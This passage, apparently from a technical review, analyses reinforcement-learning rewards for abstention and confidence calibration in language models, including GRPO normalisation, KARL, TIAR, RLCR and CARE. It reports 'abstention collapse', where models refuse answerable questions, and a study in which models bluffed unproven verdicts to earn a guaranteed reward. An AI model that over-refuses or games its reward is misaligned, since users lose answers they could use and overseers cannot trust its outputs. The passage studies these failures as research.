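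It does not suit someone who will act on the answer without checking it, such as a person asking for the maximum dose of a painkiller. On 100 questions with a solve rate of 0.25, a model that always answers gets 25 right and 75 wrong. If each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, the total is about +6. If each wrong answer loses 3 points instead, the total is −200, and the user would be much better off with a model that abstained.

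Medicine does not always call for a high threshold, however. Pan and colleagues warn that a model could also do harm by withholding life-saving information it has. A doctor may want to see an unlikely diagnosis if they can check it quickly, while a patient at home may not.

The best argument for a low threshold during training is that p can change. If the model sometimes finds the right answer, rewarding that answer may make it more common, whereas a model that learns to abstain stops producing answers that could be rewarded. In the *KARL* experiments, training with a binary reward raised Llama's accuracy on the search questions from 38.7% to 56.3%. Llama had abstained on only 6% of these questions before training, so most of the gain must have come from questions it previously got wrong.

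But a user normally receives one answer, so it doesn't help them that the model might have been right on another attempt. If p is still 0.25 when training ends, the model has learned to give an answer that is usually wrong.

A developer could make KARL stricter by requiring more than one correct answer before treating a prompt as answerable. Suppose correct answers always earn +1, and abstentions earn +1 whenever the group has fewer correct answers than required. In a group of eight where the other seven responses all attempt an answer, requiring four correct answers would set the threshold at 0.5, and requiring six would raise it to about 0.69.

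## How group-relative training changes these rewards

The thresholds in the last section compare average rewards, but GRPO turns rewards into advantages before training the model. Subtracting the group's mean removes any part of the reward that all the answers share. Dividing by the standard deviation removes much of the information about how much their rewards differ. Rewards that look very different can therefore train a model in nearly the same way.

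### Rewards that every answer shares

Suppose the reward for an answer has a part f that depends only on the prompt and a part g that depends on the answer. Subtracting the mean gives:

(f + g) − (f + mean of g) = g − mean of g

The shared part disappears. It doesn't affect the standard deviation either.

Group-relative training compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt, which is a serious problem for the reward that Zhou and colleagues published for emotional support conversations. Its two main terms, the solve rate and the entropy, are the same for every answer to a prompt. Only the penalty for drifting from the starting model can differ between answers. When reinforcement learning begins, the model is identical to the starting model, so that penalty is zero for every answer. All answers to a prompt then get the same reward and every advantage is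 zero, so the formula, taken literally, would never change the model.

The models did change, and Qwen's bias on ESConv ended well below its level under plain GRPO, so the program must have computed something other than the published formula. It may have marked each answer's own strategy right or wrong, or compared answers to different prompts, but Zhou and colleagues do not say. Their results support some reward of this general kind, but only weakly support the published formula.

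FAITH, the method that describes the model's knowledge in words, has a similar problem, because the value it attaches to each description is the same for every answer to a prompt. FAITH uses PPO, whose second network can learn to predict that value, and subtracting the prediction then removes it. Even before the network learns this, the value doesn't push training in a consistent direction. Adding the same amount to the reward of every possible answer can't make them all more likely, because their probabilities must add up to 1. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) uses the same fact to prove that a baseline taken from a separate group of answers does not bias training. Without the shared value, FAITH's reward is just the point for a correct answer, which is a binary reward.

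A bonus that doesn't depend on the model's answer can still work if it varies within a group of attempts. EchoSpec trains models that search Wikipedia before answering, and gives a bonus for finding the passage that contains the answer. Each attempt runs its own searches, so some attempts earn the bonus and others don't. For any set of passages, the bonus is the same whether the model answers or abstains. It therefore encourages searching without changing how confident the model should be before it answers.

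### An entropy reward for each answer

The entropy term can still affect the reward after the subtraction if each answer gets its own part of it. Let q be the fraction of the sampled answers that use the same strategy as a particular answer. Replacing the entropy with −log q gives rare strategies a higher value than common ones. The average over the group is still the entropy, because a strategy used by a fraction q of the answers contributes −q log q to the average.

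The solve rate needs the same treatment, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Take the earlier example of a weakly known prompt with eight possible strategies and ten answers:

| Answers | q | Published reward | Reward for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 on the correct strategy | 0.6 | 1.17 | 1.75 |
| 3 on one wrong strategy | 0.3 | 1.17 | 0.42 |
| 1 on another wrong strategy | 0.1 | 1.17 | −0.11 |

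The rewards in the last column average 1.17, the same as the published reward, but they differ between answers, so GRPO can now assign the answers different advantages. On unknown prompts the sign of the entropy term is reversed, so the rarest strategies get the highest rewards.

This repair keeps one flaw of the original. If one answer is correct and the other nine share a wrong strategy, the correct answer earns 0.89 and each wrong one earns 0.95. The gap is tiny, but dividing by the standard deviation makes it large, so the correct answer gets an advantage of −3.00 and each wrong answer gets +0.33.

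### How division erases the size of a penalty

More generally, when a group contains only two different rewards, the advantages depend on how many answers received each one, not on how far apart the rewards are.

Yang and colleagues prove this for the groups that matter most for abstention, those with no correct answer. Suppose k of the G answers abstain and earn 0, while the rest are wrong and lose L points. The mean is −L(G − k)/G and the standard deviation is L√(k(G − k))/G. Both are proportional to L, so it cancels:

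- advantage of an abstention = +√((G − k)/k)
- advantage of a wrong answer = −√(k/(G − k))

The table applies this to a group with two abstentions and six wrong answers.

| Penalty L | Abstention, mean subtracted | Wrong answer, mean subtracted | Abstention, after division | Wrong answer, after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.075 | −0.025 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
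| 9 | +6.75 | −2.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

A developer who sets the penalty L to 0.1 wants the model to answer whenever it has more than about a 9% chance of being right. But on a question where every attempt fails, GRPO encourages abstention as strongly as it would if L were 9.

When Yang and colleagues trained a model with a penalty of 0.1 and the usual division, it was abstaining on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 training steps. They then dropped the division and only subtracted the mean. In those runs, raising the penalty L from 0 to 0.2 steadily increased abstention on questions whose evidence they had deleted from Wikipedia, from 31.3% to 44.9%. Accuracy with the evidence intact fell from 24.7% to 20.9%.

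### How division moves the answering threshold

Subtracting the group's mean reward alone leaves the threshold at L/(1 + L), whatever the mix of answers, but also dividing by the standard deviation can change it. Suppose seven of eight answers abstain and one attempts the question. The attempt's advantage is √7, or about 2.65, if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong. Its average advantage is therefore positive only if it is right more than half the time, whether the developer chose a penalty of 0.1 or 9. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, credit this result to Che and colleagues, who describe it as replacing the chosen penalty with a penalty of 1.

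The next table gives the threshold for other mixtures, calculated for groups of eight. The threshold is the solve rate at which the average advantage of an abstention is zero. Below it, training makes abstention more likely.

| Abstentions in the group | Penalty of 0.1 | Ternary reward | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

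The ternary reward keeps its threshold of 0.5 because it treats gains and losses symmetrically. With a penalty of 0.1, the threshold is well above the intended 0.09 even when only one answer abstains, and it rises as abstention becomes more common. The higher threshold then leads to still more abstention.

KARL's column is close to the one for the uniform rule with a penalty of 0.1, even though KARL gives a larger reward for abstaining on questions the model never gets right. That larger reward makes no difference here because, when a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives both rules the same advantages.

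Dividing by the group's standard deviation also softens one of KARL's apparent weaknesses, which is that average reward gives a model that has nearly stopped answering no incentive to start again. If a lone attempt succeeds, the rewards for the seven abstentions in its group drop to −1, and the attempt gets an advantage of +2.65. GRPO therefore encourages the model to resume answering questions it gets right more than half the time.

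### Where KARL and the ternary reward differ

Under the same rule, KARL's reward and the ternary reward give identical advantages in groups with one or two kinds of response. The advantages differ only when a group contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions together.

Suppose two answers are correct, three are wrong and three are abstentions:

| Response | Ternary reward | Ternary advantage | KARL reward | KARL advantage |
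|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1 | +1.44 | +1 | +1.73 |
| Abstention | 0 | +0.16 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1.12 | −1 | −0.58 |

The ternary reward slightly encourages abstention here, while KARL discourages it as much as it discourages a wrong answer. KARL also penalises each wrong answer about half as strongly as the ternary reward does.

These figures assume the standard form of GRPO, which *KARL* uses. Its formula subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation plus a small constant. The formula doesn't specify which of the two common versions of the standard deviation to use, but the one not assumed here would shrink all the advantages by only about 6%.

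The difference matters more when more groups contain all three kinds of response. If a model gets most questions either always right or always wrong, such groups are rare and the two rewards have nearly the same effect.

### Abstention collapse

In *KARL*'s experiments, the ternary reward often made models abstain too much early in training. To find out why, the researchers sampled eight responses to each question from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They looked at the groups containing both abstentions and answers, since only these affect how often a model abstains. In most of these groups, every answer was wrong.

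When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, any reward that ranks abstaining above a wrong answer gives the abstentions a positive advantage. Reinforcing abstention is right for each of these questions, since every attempt to answer failed. But the model can learn to say "I don't know" in general before it learns when to say it. It then abstains on questions it could have answered, which leaves fewer correct answers for training to reinforce.

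If the model abstains on everything, all the rewards in a group are equal and learning stops. Learning slows well before that. When a model abstains 99% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight contain at least one attempt, and the other groups provide no learning signal.

The researchers trained Llama with batches of 64, 128 and 256 questions. Accuracy dropped early in all three ternary runs, and with batches of 64 the model was quickly abstaining on every question. In the main comparison, Llama abstained on 53.6% of the Google search questions after training with the ternary reward, and Qwen on 83.0%. Before training, Qwen had abstained on 32.5% of them and Llama on 6.0%.

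### KARL's two stages

KARL delays part of the pressure to abstain in order to avoid the collapse. In the first half of training, a random half of the questions use a binary reward and the rest use KARL's reward. The binary reward doesn't encourage abstention in groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In the second half, all questions use KARL's reward, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions.

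*KARL* scores the results with a reliability measure that combines the shares of correct answers (T), abstentions (U) and wrong answers (F):

reliability = (1 − U)(1 − F) + U × T

A model that always answers gets a score equal to its accuracy, and one that always abstains gets 0. The table shows Llama's results on the search questions as percentages.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Reliability |
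|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary reward throughout | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 59.8 |
| KARL's reward throughout | 36.0 | 50.0 | 14.0 | 61.0 |
| First stage 25% binary | 42.4 | 35.5 | 22.1 | 65.3 |
| First stage 50% binary (default) | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 66.8 |
| First stage 75% binary | 39.3 | 47.0 | 13.7 | 64.2 |
| First stage 100% binary | 55.5 | 0.0 | 44.5 | 55.5 |
| 50% binary, no second stage | 50.6 | 18.0 | 31.4 | 65.4 |

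On these questions, KARL's reward alone does little better than the ternary reward, as the comparison of advantages suggests. The schedule accounts for 5.8 of the 7.0 points of improvement. On a set of biomedical questions, the reward accounts for most of the improvement. The ternary reward scores 63.5, KARL's reward alone scores 76.5, and the full method scores 79.7. KARL's reward can therefore raise scores substantially, even though it differs from the ternary reward in only one kind of group.

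If the first stage of training uses only binary rewards, the model has stopped saying "I don't know" by the end of that stage. The second stage then has no abstentions to reward, so the model does not start abstaining again.

The length of the first stage also changes the balance between answering and abstaining. As it grows from none of the training to all of it, accuracy rises from 36.0% to 50.6% and abstention falls from 50.0% to 18.0%. Some of these changes barely affect the reliability measure. Leaving out the second stage lowers reliability by only 1.4 points but nearly doubles the share of wrong answers, which is a large difference for a user who might act on one.

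The results for different shares of binary reward are less orderly. Abstention falls when the share rises from 0% to 25%, increases at 50% and 75%, then drops to zero at 100%. Nothing in the method predicts this pattern, and some of it may be chance because each setting has only one reported result.

The choice of training questions also matters. The researchers also trained Llama only on questions it already answered correctly about 90% of the time. Nearly every group then contained a correct answer, so KARL almost never rewarded an abstention. The resulting model got 51.0% of the test questions wrong and abstained on 0.5%. Training on questions it answered correctly about 10% of the time gave nearly the same reliability as training on the standard set.

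### TIAR's correction

TIAR adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of an abstention, not to its reward, where p is the share of attempts that are correct. Pan and colleagues chose this because of what they call the coupling problem, in which changing the reward for abstentions changes the group's mean and standard deviation and so affects the advantage of every other answer.

Take the earlier group of two correct answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, where 1 − 2p is 0.33.

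| Method | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary reward | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 |
| 1 − 2p used as the reward | +1.35 | −0.96 | +0.58 |
| 1 − 2p added to the advantage (TIAR) | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.63 |

On hard questions, where correct answers are rare and most worth reinforcing, putting 1 − 2p in the reward weakens the encouragement for them by about a tenth. TIAR leaves the advantages of the other answers unchanged.

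A second and possibly more important reason to make the change after the division is that it would otherwise have no effect in the groups where it is largest. If every attempt in a group fails, 1 − 2p raises the reward for abstaining from 0 to +1, but the group still contains only two different rewards, so the division cancels the increase. The same happens when every attempt succeeds and the reward for abstaining falls to −1.

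Pan and colleagues tested the coupled version on AbstentionBench, a collection of datasets that includes questions with no good answer. Its main score, F1, is high only if a model abstains on most of the questions where it should and few of the others. After 20 training steps, the coupled version had an accuracy of 66.31% and an F1 of 72.60, compared with 67.07% and 72.45 for the ternary reward. Its accuracy was lower on 16 datasets and higher on six, so the loss is fairly consistent, but it comes from one run of each method.

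They also varied the strength of TIAR's correction by multiplying it by a constant. At full strength, F1 was higher than with no correction on 17 of 31 datasets, and accuracy was almost the same (72.6%, compared with 72.7% uncorrected). At a strength of 0.3, both scores collapsed. It is unclear why a weak correction would do more harm than a strong one or none. Pan and colleagues suggest that it destabilises training without giving a useful signal, but a single bad run could also explain the result. The uncorrected ternary model's accuracy is 72.7% in this comparison but 67.07% in the other, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

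TIAR could also make abstention collapse more likely. In a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, it raises each abstention's advantage from 1.73 to 2.73. *KARL* attributes the collapse to groups of this kind. Pan and colleagues did not see a collapse, but their test lasted only 20 steps.

### Rising accuracy moves the threshold

So far p has been a fixed property of the question. Bottman and Oblomkov study what happens when p changes during training. They consider a choice between a response with a guaranteed reward, b, and an attempt that earns r if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Attempts become more common when p × r is greater than b.

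Adding L to every reward makes no difference to GRPO. After this change, "I don't know" always earns L, a correct answer earns 1 + L and a wrong one earns 0. Attempts then become more common when p(1 + L) exceeds L, where p is the probability of a correct answer. This happens when p is above the usual threshold of L/(1 + L).

If the average reward for attempts is slightly below the certain reward, attempts start to disappear. But training also makes the remaining attempts more accurate, and the race in the paper's title is between these two effects. Attempts recover if p passes the threshold while the model still makes enough of them. Otherwise they die out and the model is stuck.

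#### Testing the race

The main experiments used logic puzzles in which a model had to say whether a conclusion followed from some facts and rules. The model could bluff by claiming without proof that the conclusion followed, which earned a guaranteed reward. Or it could try to show that the conclusion didn't follow, and a program checked the attempt.

Bottman and Oblomkov compared this checker with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random. The lottery's odds matched the model's original success rate, so both rewards had the same average value at the start, but only the checker rewarded improvement. They set the average value of an attempt at 95% of the bluff's, and the model at first became less honest in all eight runs. It recovered in the four runs with the checker, ending with honest answers on 68% to 85% of the relevant puzzles, but ended at 1% or below in the four lottery runs.

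The checker can't prevent collapse when a model starts too far below the threshold. At 80%, every run collapsed. At 93%, one of two otherwise identical runs with the checker ended honest, and the other was still recovering when training stopped. Chance can evidently decide the outcome near the threshold, so the single runs in *KARL* and *TIAR* warrant caution.

A model can retain what it knows after a collapse. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations to detect whether a conclusion followed. The collapsed models from the main set of puzzles almost always gave the same verdict, but the same classifier still ranked the two kinds of puzzle correctly 92% to 99% of the time.

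#### Abstaining on grade-school mathematics

They also tested abstention directly by training a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. Before training, it abstained on 2% of the problems, and 70.1% of its answers to the training problems were right. At that accuracy, answering and abstaining have the same expected reward when the penalty is about 2.34. The table shows the results after 100 steps with penalties above and below this value.

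| Penalty for a wrong answer | Accuracy needed to answer | Runs | Abstention on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 65% | 1 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 1 | about 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 2 | 99% or more |

With a penalty of 2.93, the model started below the required accuracy but exceeded it within 40 steps, so it kept answering. With a penalty of 9.38, its accuracy rose to 80% in one run and 77% in the other, below the required 90%, and it stopped answering.

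In the last two runs, the model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training, where answering was clearly the better choice at any of these penalties. With the two lowest penalties, it went on answering most of the problems whose own solve rates were below the threshold. Whether the model abstained seems to have depended mainly on how its overall accuracy compared with the threshold, and much less on its solve rate for each problem. In the run with a penalty of 2.93, the model was somewhat selective, abstaining on 11% of the problems it had originally solved at most five times out of eight and on 1% of the others.

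#### Why one prompt affects another

A reward for one prompt changes parameters that the model uses for every prompt. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this on the logic puzzles by calculating how an update on one kind of puzzle would change the model's verdict on another. Before training, an update would have changed the verdict on the other kind about as much as on the same kind.

In an experiment with computer code, a model had to say whether programs contained bugs. In one run it trained only on buggy programs. At the start it recognised 80% of correct programs as correct, but after 30 steps it called all the correct programs buggy. These effects were not measured for abstention, but the same mechanism would explain why the mathematics model gave up on easy problems, and why KARL's model stopped abstaining after training only on easy questions.

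It may also explain the collapse under the ternary reward, whose threshold is 0.5. Before training, about 41% of Llama's attempts at the search questions and about 34% of Qwen's were right, both below the threshold. Qwen, which was further below it, ended up abstaining more. Two models are too few to establish the pattern, especially since Qwen also abstained more at the start.

#### When to raise the penalty

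If the threshold depends on current accuracy, a developer can start with a mild penalty and increase it once accuracy has risen. Bottman and Oblomkov tested a version of this on harder logic puzzles. They first rewarded a model only for valid proofs, then switched to a reward that had made the original model mostly dishonest. In three runs, the prepared model's honesty never fell below 67%. Without the preparation, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and recovered to at most 47% by the end.

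KARL's first stage serves a similar purpose, but KARL always switches halfway through training. The race suggests switching once the model's accuracy on the questions it attempts exceeds the stricter reward's threshold, which is 50% for a ternary reward. Llama's 56.3% on the search questions after training with the binary reward would be enough. Qwen reached only 37.0%, so it would probably still drift toward abstention and would need a smaller penalty or easier questions. No one has tested this rule on factual questions, and the thresholds in these experiments come from training that subtracts the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that dividing would have moved the threshold on one set of logic puzzles from 1 to about 0.77 times the value of a bluff, so a developer using standard GRPO would need to measure the threshold again.

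## Uniform rewards that ask for a stated confidence

The abstention rewards described so far set the threshold for answering during training, and GRPO can shift that threshold. A developer can instead have the model answer every question and state how likely the answer is to be right. Whoever uses the answer then decides whether that probability is high enough. The reward still has to make the stated probability accurate, but the same reward rule can do this for every prompt.

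### How RLCR rewards an accurate probability

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons about a question, answers it, discusses what might be wrong with the answer, and ends with a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

reward = c − (q − c)²

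The first term is a binary reward. The second subtracts the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. A correct answer therefore earns 2q − q², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the average reward is:

p(2q − q²) + (1 − p)(−q²) = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

Since (q − p)² is never negative, the average is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The table shows this for a model with a 60% chance of being right.

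| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

Because p² rises with p, the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns at most 0.09. "I don't know" is never correct, so it earns at most 0. RLCR therefore trains a model to attempt every question and leaves abstention to a later step.

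Without the correctness term, a model does best under the Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it learned to give empty or trivial answers, and its accuracy fell to zero. The logarithmic score, another standard measure of forecasts, has a similar problem even with the correctness term, because its penalty for confident errors has no upper limit. In a simple guessing game, a model trained with it gave an invalid answer almost every time. On real questions, the model did not collapse, but it was slightly less accurate than one trained with the Brier score and the correctness term.

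### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. One training set had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They deleted one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model had to notice when evidence was missing. The other had 15,000 mathematics problems.

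Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers sorted by stated confidence, with larger groups counting for more. The "other tasks" are six datasets for the HotpotQA models and five for the mathematics models. The classifier is a second model that predicts whether each answer is right.

| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
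|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, tested on HotpotQA | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, binary reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None, tested on mathematics | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, binary reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, binary reward and classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
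| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On its training tasks, RLCR was almost as accurate as the binary reward and much better calibrated. On other tasks, the binary reward made calibration worse than before training, while RLCR roughly halved the calibration error.

Most of the improvement comes from the reward, not from the written discussion of uncertainty. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model had a calibration error of 0.09 when told to skip the discussion, while the model trained with the binary reward had an error of 0.34 when asked to include it.

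Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which has the same threshold as the ternary reward. When they then told the model not to abstain and asked for its confidence, its calibration error was 0.31. This comparison gives RLCR an advantage, because the model had not been trained to state a probability.

The averages for other tasks don't show how large the errors on individual tasks can be. After training on HotpotQA, the RLCR model got 12.1% of SimpleQA's obscure factual questions right, with a calibration error of 0.34. On CommonsenseQA, a much easier multiple-choice test, it got 91.3% right, with an error of 0.30. If it was consistently overconfident on SimpleQA and underconfident on CommonsenseQA, its average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, a difference of only 15 points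 when accuracy differed by 79.

One SimpleQA question asks who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The answer is Annick Bricaud. The model trained with the binary reward named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The RLCR model named "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence, after writing that the name was not well known in oceanography. Both answers are hallucinations, but a program that withheld answers with confidence below 50% would have stopped the second.

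### Letting each user set the threshold

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, design the reward around a user who wants an answer only if its chance of being right is at least t. They first tried Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state the error penalty in the question. During training they varied t at random, put it in the prompt, and subtracted t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The model abstained about as often whatever t was, and it abstained too much even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

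They then had the model state a confidence q, and a program withheld the answer if q was below a threshold t. For a given t, the reward is +1 for showing the user a correct answer, −1 for showing a wrong one, and 2t − 1 for withholding the answer. If an answer has probability p of being correct, showing it earns 2p − 1 on average, so showing it is better than withholding it when p is above t.

The reward used in training is the average over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The program shows the answer for every threshold up to q, which contributes +q or −q. It withholds the answer for the rest, which contributes the integral of 2t − 1 from q to 1, or q − q². The totals are:

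- correct answer: q + (q − q²) = 2q − q²
- wrong answer: −q + (q − q²) = −q²

These are exactly RLCR's rewards, so RLCR trains a model for a population of users in which every threshold is equally common, while the ternary reward suits a population in which everyone has a threshold of 0.5. A developer who expects a different population can weight the thresholds differently. Wu and colleagues also tested a version that gives extra weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, for users who want either a guess or near-certainty.

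Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. The table's third column shows how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves compared with showing every answer, averaged over all thresholds. (They report its logarithm.) Ranking is the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

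| Model | Accuracy if it always answers | Improvement in right-to-wrong ratio | Ranking | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, binary reward | 36.1% | 1.1 times | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 3, all thresholds equal | 39.5% | 2.2 times | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 3, extra weight on extremes | 36.4% | 3.0 times | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 3, confidence from PPO's second network | 38.7% | 3.3 times | 0.88 | 0.06 |
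| GPT-5, asked for its confidence | 68.0% | 1.2 times | 0.71 | 0.16 |

PPO already trains a second network to predict the reward, so when the reward is binary, that network's output can serve as a confidence. This confidence did best on two of the measures here but transferred poorly to factual questions.

The small model gained much more from withholding answers than GPT-5 did, though only the small model had been trained to do this. The ratio of right to wrong answers rose from about 0.65 to 1.5 for the Qwen model with equal thresholds. GPT-5's ratio remained higher, rising from about 2.1 to 2.6.

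On SimpleQA, the same Qwen model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly. Training on mathematics improved its ranking of answers from 0.56 to 0.70 and reduced its calibration error from 0.82 to 0.46. Wu and colleagues describe that error as on par with those of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's error is 0.45, but Grok-4's is 0.31 and GPT-5's is 0.10. A model with the same accuracy that always stated a confidence of 0 would have an error of only about 0.06. The ability to rank answers seems to carry over from mathematics to facts better than calibration does.

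### When the threshold is strict

Good calibration on average may not be enough for a user who can tolerate few errors. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, rank answers by stated confidence and measure the largest share a user could accept if at most 5% of the accepted answers can be wrong. For a model trained on mathematics with RLCR, that share was 0.8%, although the model got 73.1% of the problems right. With the version of Wu and colleagues' reward that favours extreme thresholds, the share was zero.

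This can happen when many answers have the same stated confidence. Suppose a model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.95, its highest value, and 8% of those are wrong. The calibration error for that group is only 0.03, but no threshold separates the safer answers in it from the riskier ones, so this user gets no answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that right and wrong answers to programming problems share a few confidence values even after RLCR. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that calibration error falls during this kind of training while ranking gets worse, unless the model is first trained with supervision to state its confidence.

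Rodriguez and Rohrbach's own method, CARE, pools answers to many questions and finds the confidence threshold that would meet each of several error limits. It rewards confidence above these thresholds for right answers and below them for wrong answers, and adds a bonus for varied confidence values. The share of mathematics answers a user could accept at 5% risk rose to 42.4%, while accuracy stayed the same. For models trained on HotpotQA and tested on other tasks, the share rose from 12.3% with RLCR to 23.6% with CARE.

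The CARE paper argues that RLCR fails because it pushes each confidence toward 1 or 0, depending on whether that answer was right. But for answers the model can't tell apart, those pushes balance when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that such an answer is right. Under the published formula, CARE's threshold term would itself push confidence to 1 whenever p is above 0.5 and to 0 whenever it is below, so the bonus for varied values may be largely what prevents this. CARE's scores also need not be probabilities, so a developer would have to find the right cutoff using questions with known answers, whereas a well-calibrated 0.8 tells every user that the answer has an 80% chance of being right.

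### Confidence that matches the model's own agreement

"Calibrated" can also mean that a model's stated confidence matches how consistently it gives the same answer. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) call this "faithful calibration" in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, and use "factual calibration" for stated confidence that matches accuracy. If a model names Belmopan as the capital of Toledo District in all ten attempts, a stated confidence of 100% is faithfully calibrated but not factually calibrated, because the answer is wrong every time.

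The RLMF method has the model attach a confidence to each sentence. The reward mainly measures how well these confidences match the agreement among sampled answers, and gives less weight to accuracy, factual calibration and format. The model also predicts how faithful its own confidences are. If a response is more faithful than its group's average, the program multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by a factor between 1 and 2, which is larger when the prediction is more accurate.

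Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 factual questions and tested on ten datasets, scoring faithfulness from 0 to 1.

| Model and training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, none | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1, same rewards without the extra factor | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1, RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen 3, none | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
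| Qwen 3, same rewards without the extra factor | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen 3, RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

The last column measures how well agreement among the samples predicts correctness, and lower is better. For Llama, the extra factor made the stated confidence more faithful to the agreement, but the agreement predicted correctness less well. Faithful confidence helps someone check facts only to the extent that the agreement predicts correctness.

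### Why consistency can hide doubt

The entropy reward for known prompts and An and Xu's reward both use agreement as a sign of confidence, but training can increase agreement more than it increases the model's reliability.

Suppose a model faces 100 new questions with two possible answers each. On every question it gives one answer 60% of the time and the other 40% of the time, and the more common answer is right on 60 of the questions. The rate of agreement among its samples then matches the accuracy of its more common answer. A single sampled answer is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), because the model sometimes gives the less common answer.

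Now suppose training makes the model always give the answer it used to give most often to each question. Its accuracy rises to 60%, but all ten samples now agree on every question, including the 40 it gets wrong, so the user can no longer detect its uncertainty by asking again.

RLCR would also lead the model to give the answer it considers more likely, because that answer has the higher p², but the model would learn to state a confidence of 0.6 with it. Someone looking for a lead to check could accept the answer, while someone with a threshold of 0.75 would see an abstention. Neither would need to retrain the model.

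Jin and colleagues saw overconfidence when they lowered entropy, which suggests that the loss of information is real. Theory also supports this. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding agreement with the majority drives the most likely answer's probability to 1, whether or not it is right. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) adds that the correct answer can vanish from the samples early in training, after which even a perfect checker could not pick it out.

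These last two results concern rewards computed without a reference answer. The emotional support formula uses one during training, through the solve rate, but on a new question there is no reference answer to correct the model if the answer it favours is wrong.

### The case for region-based rewards

Raising accuracy is often more important than reporting doubt precisely, and a model has the most to gain on weakly known prompts. RLCR gives some of these prompts little weight. At a stated confidence of q, its reward is 2q higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one. If a model gets a question right 20% of the time and states a confidence of 0.2, the difference is 0.4, compared with 1 for a binary reward of 1 or 0. RLCR does not divide by the standard deviation, so this smaller difference reinforces the correct answer less. A region-based reward can give such prompts as much weight as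 the developer wants.

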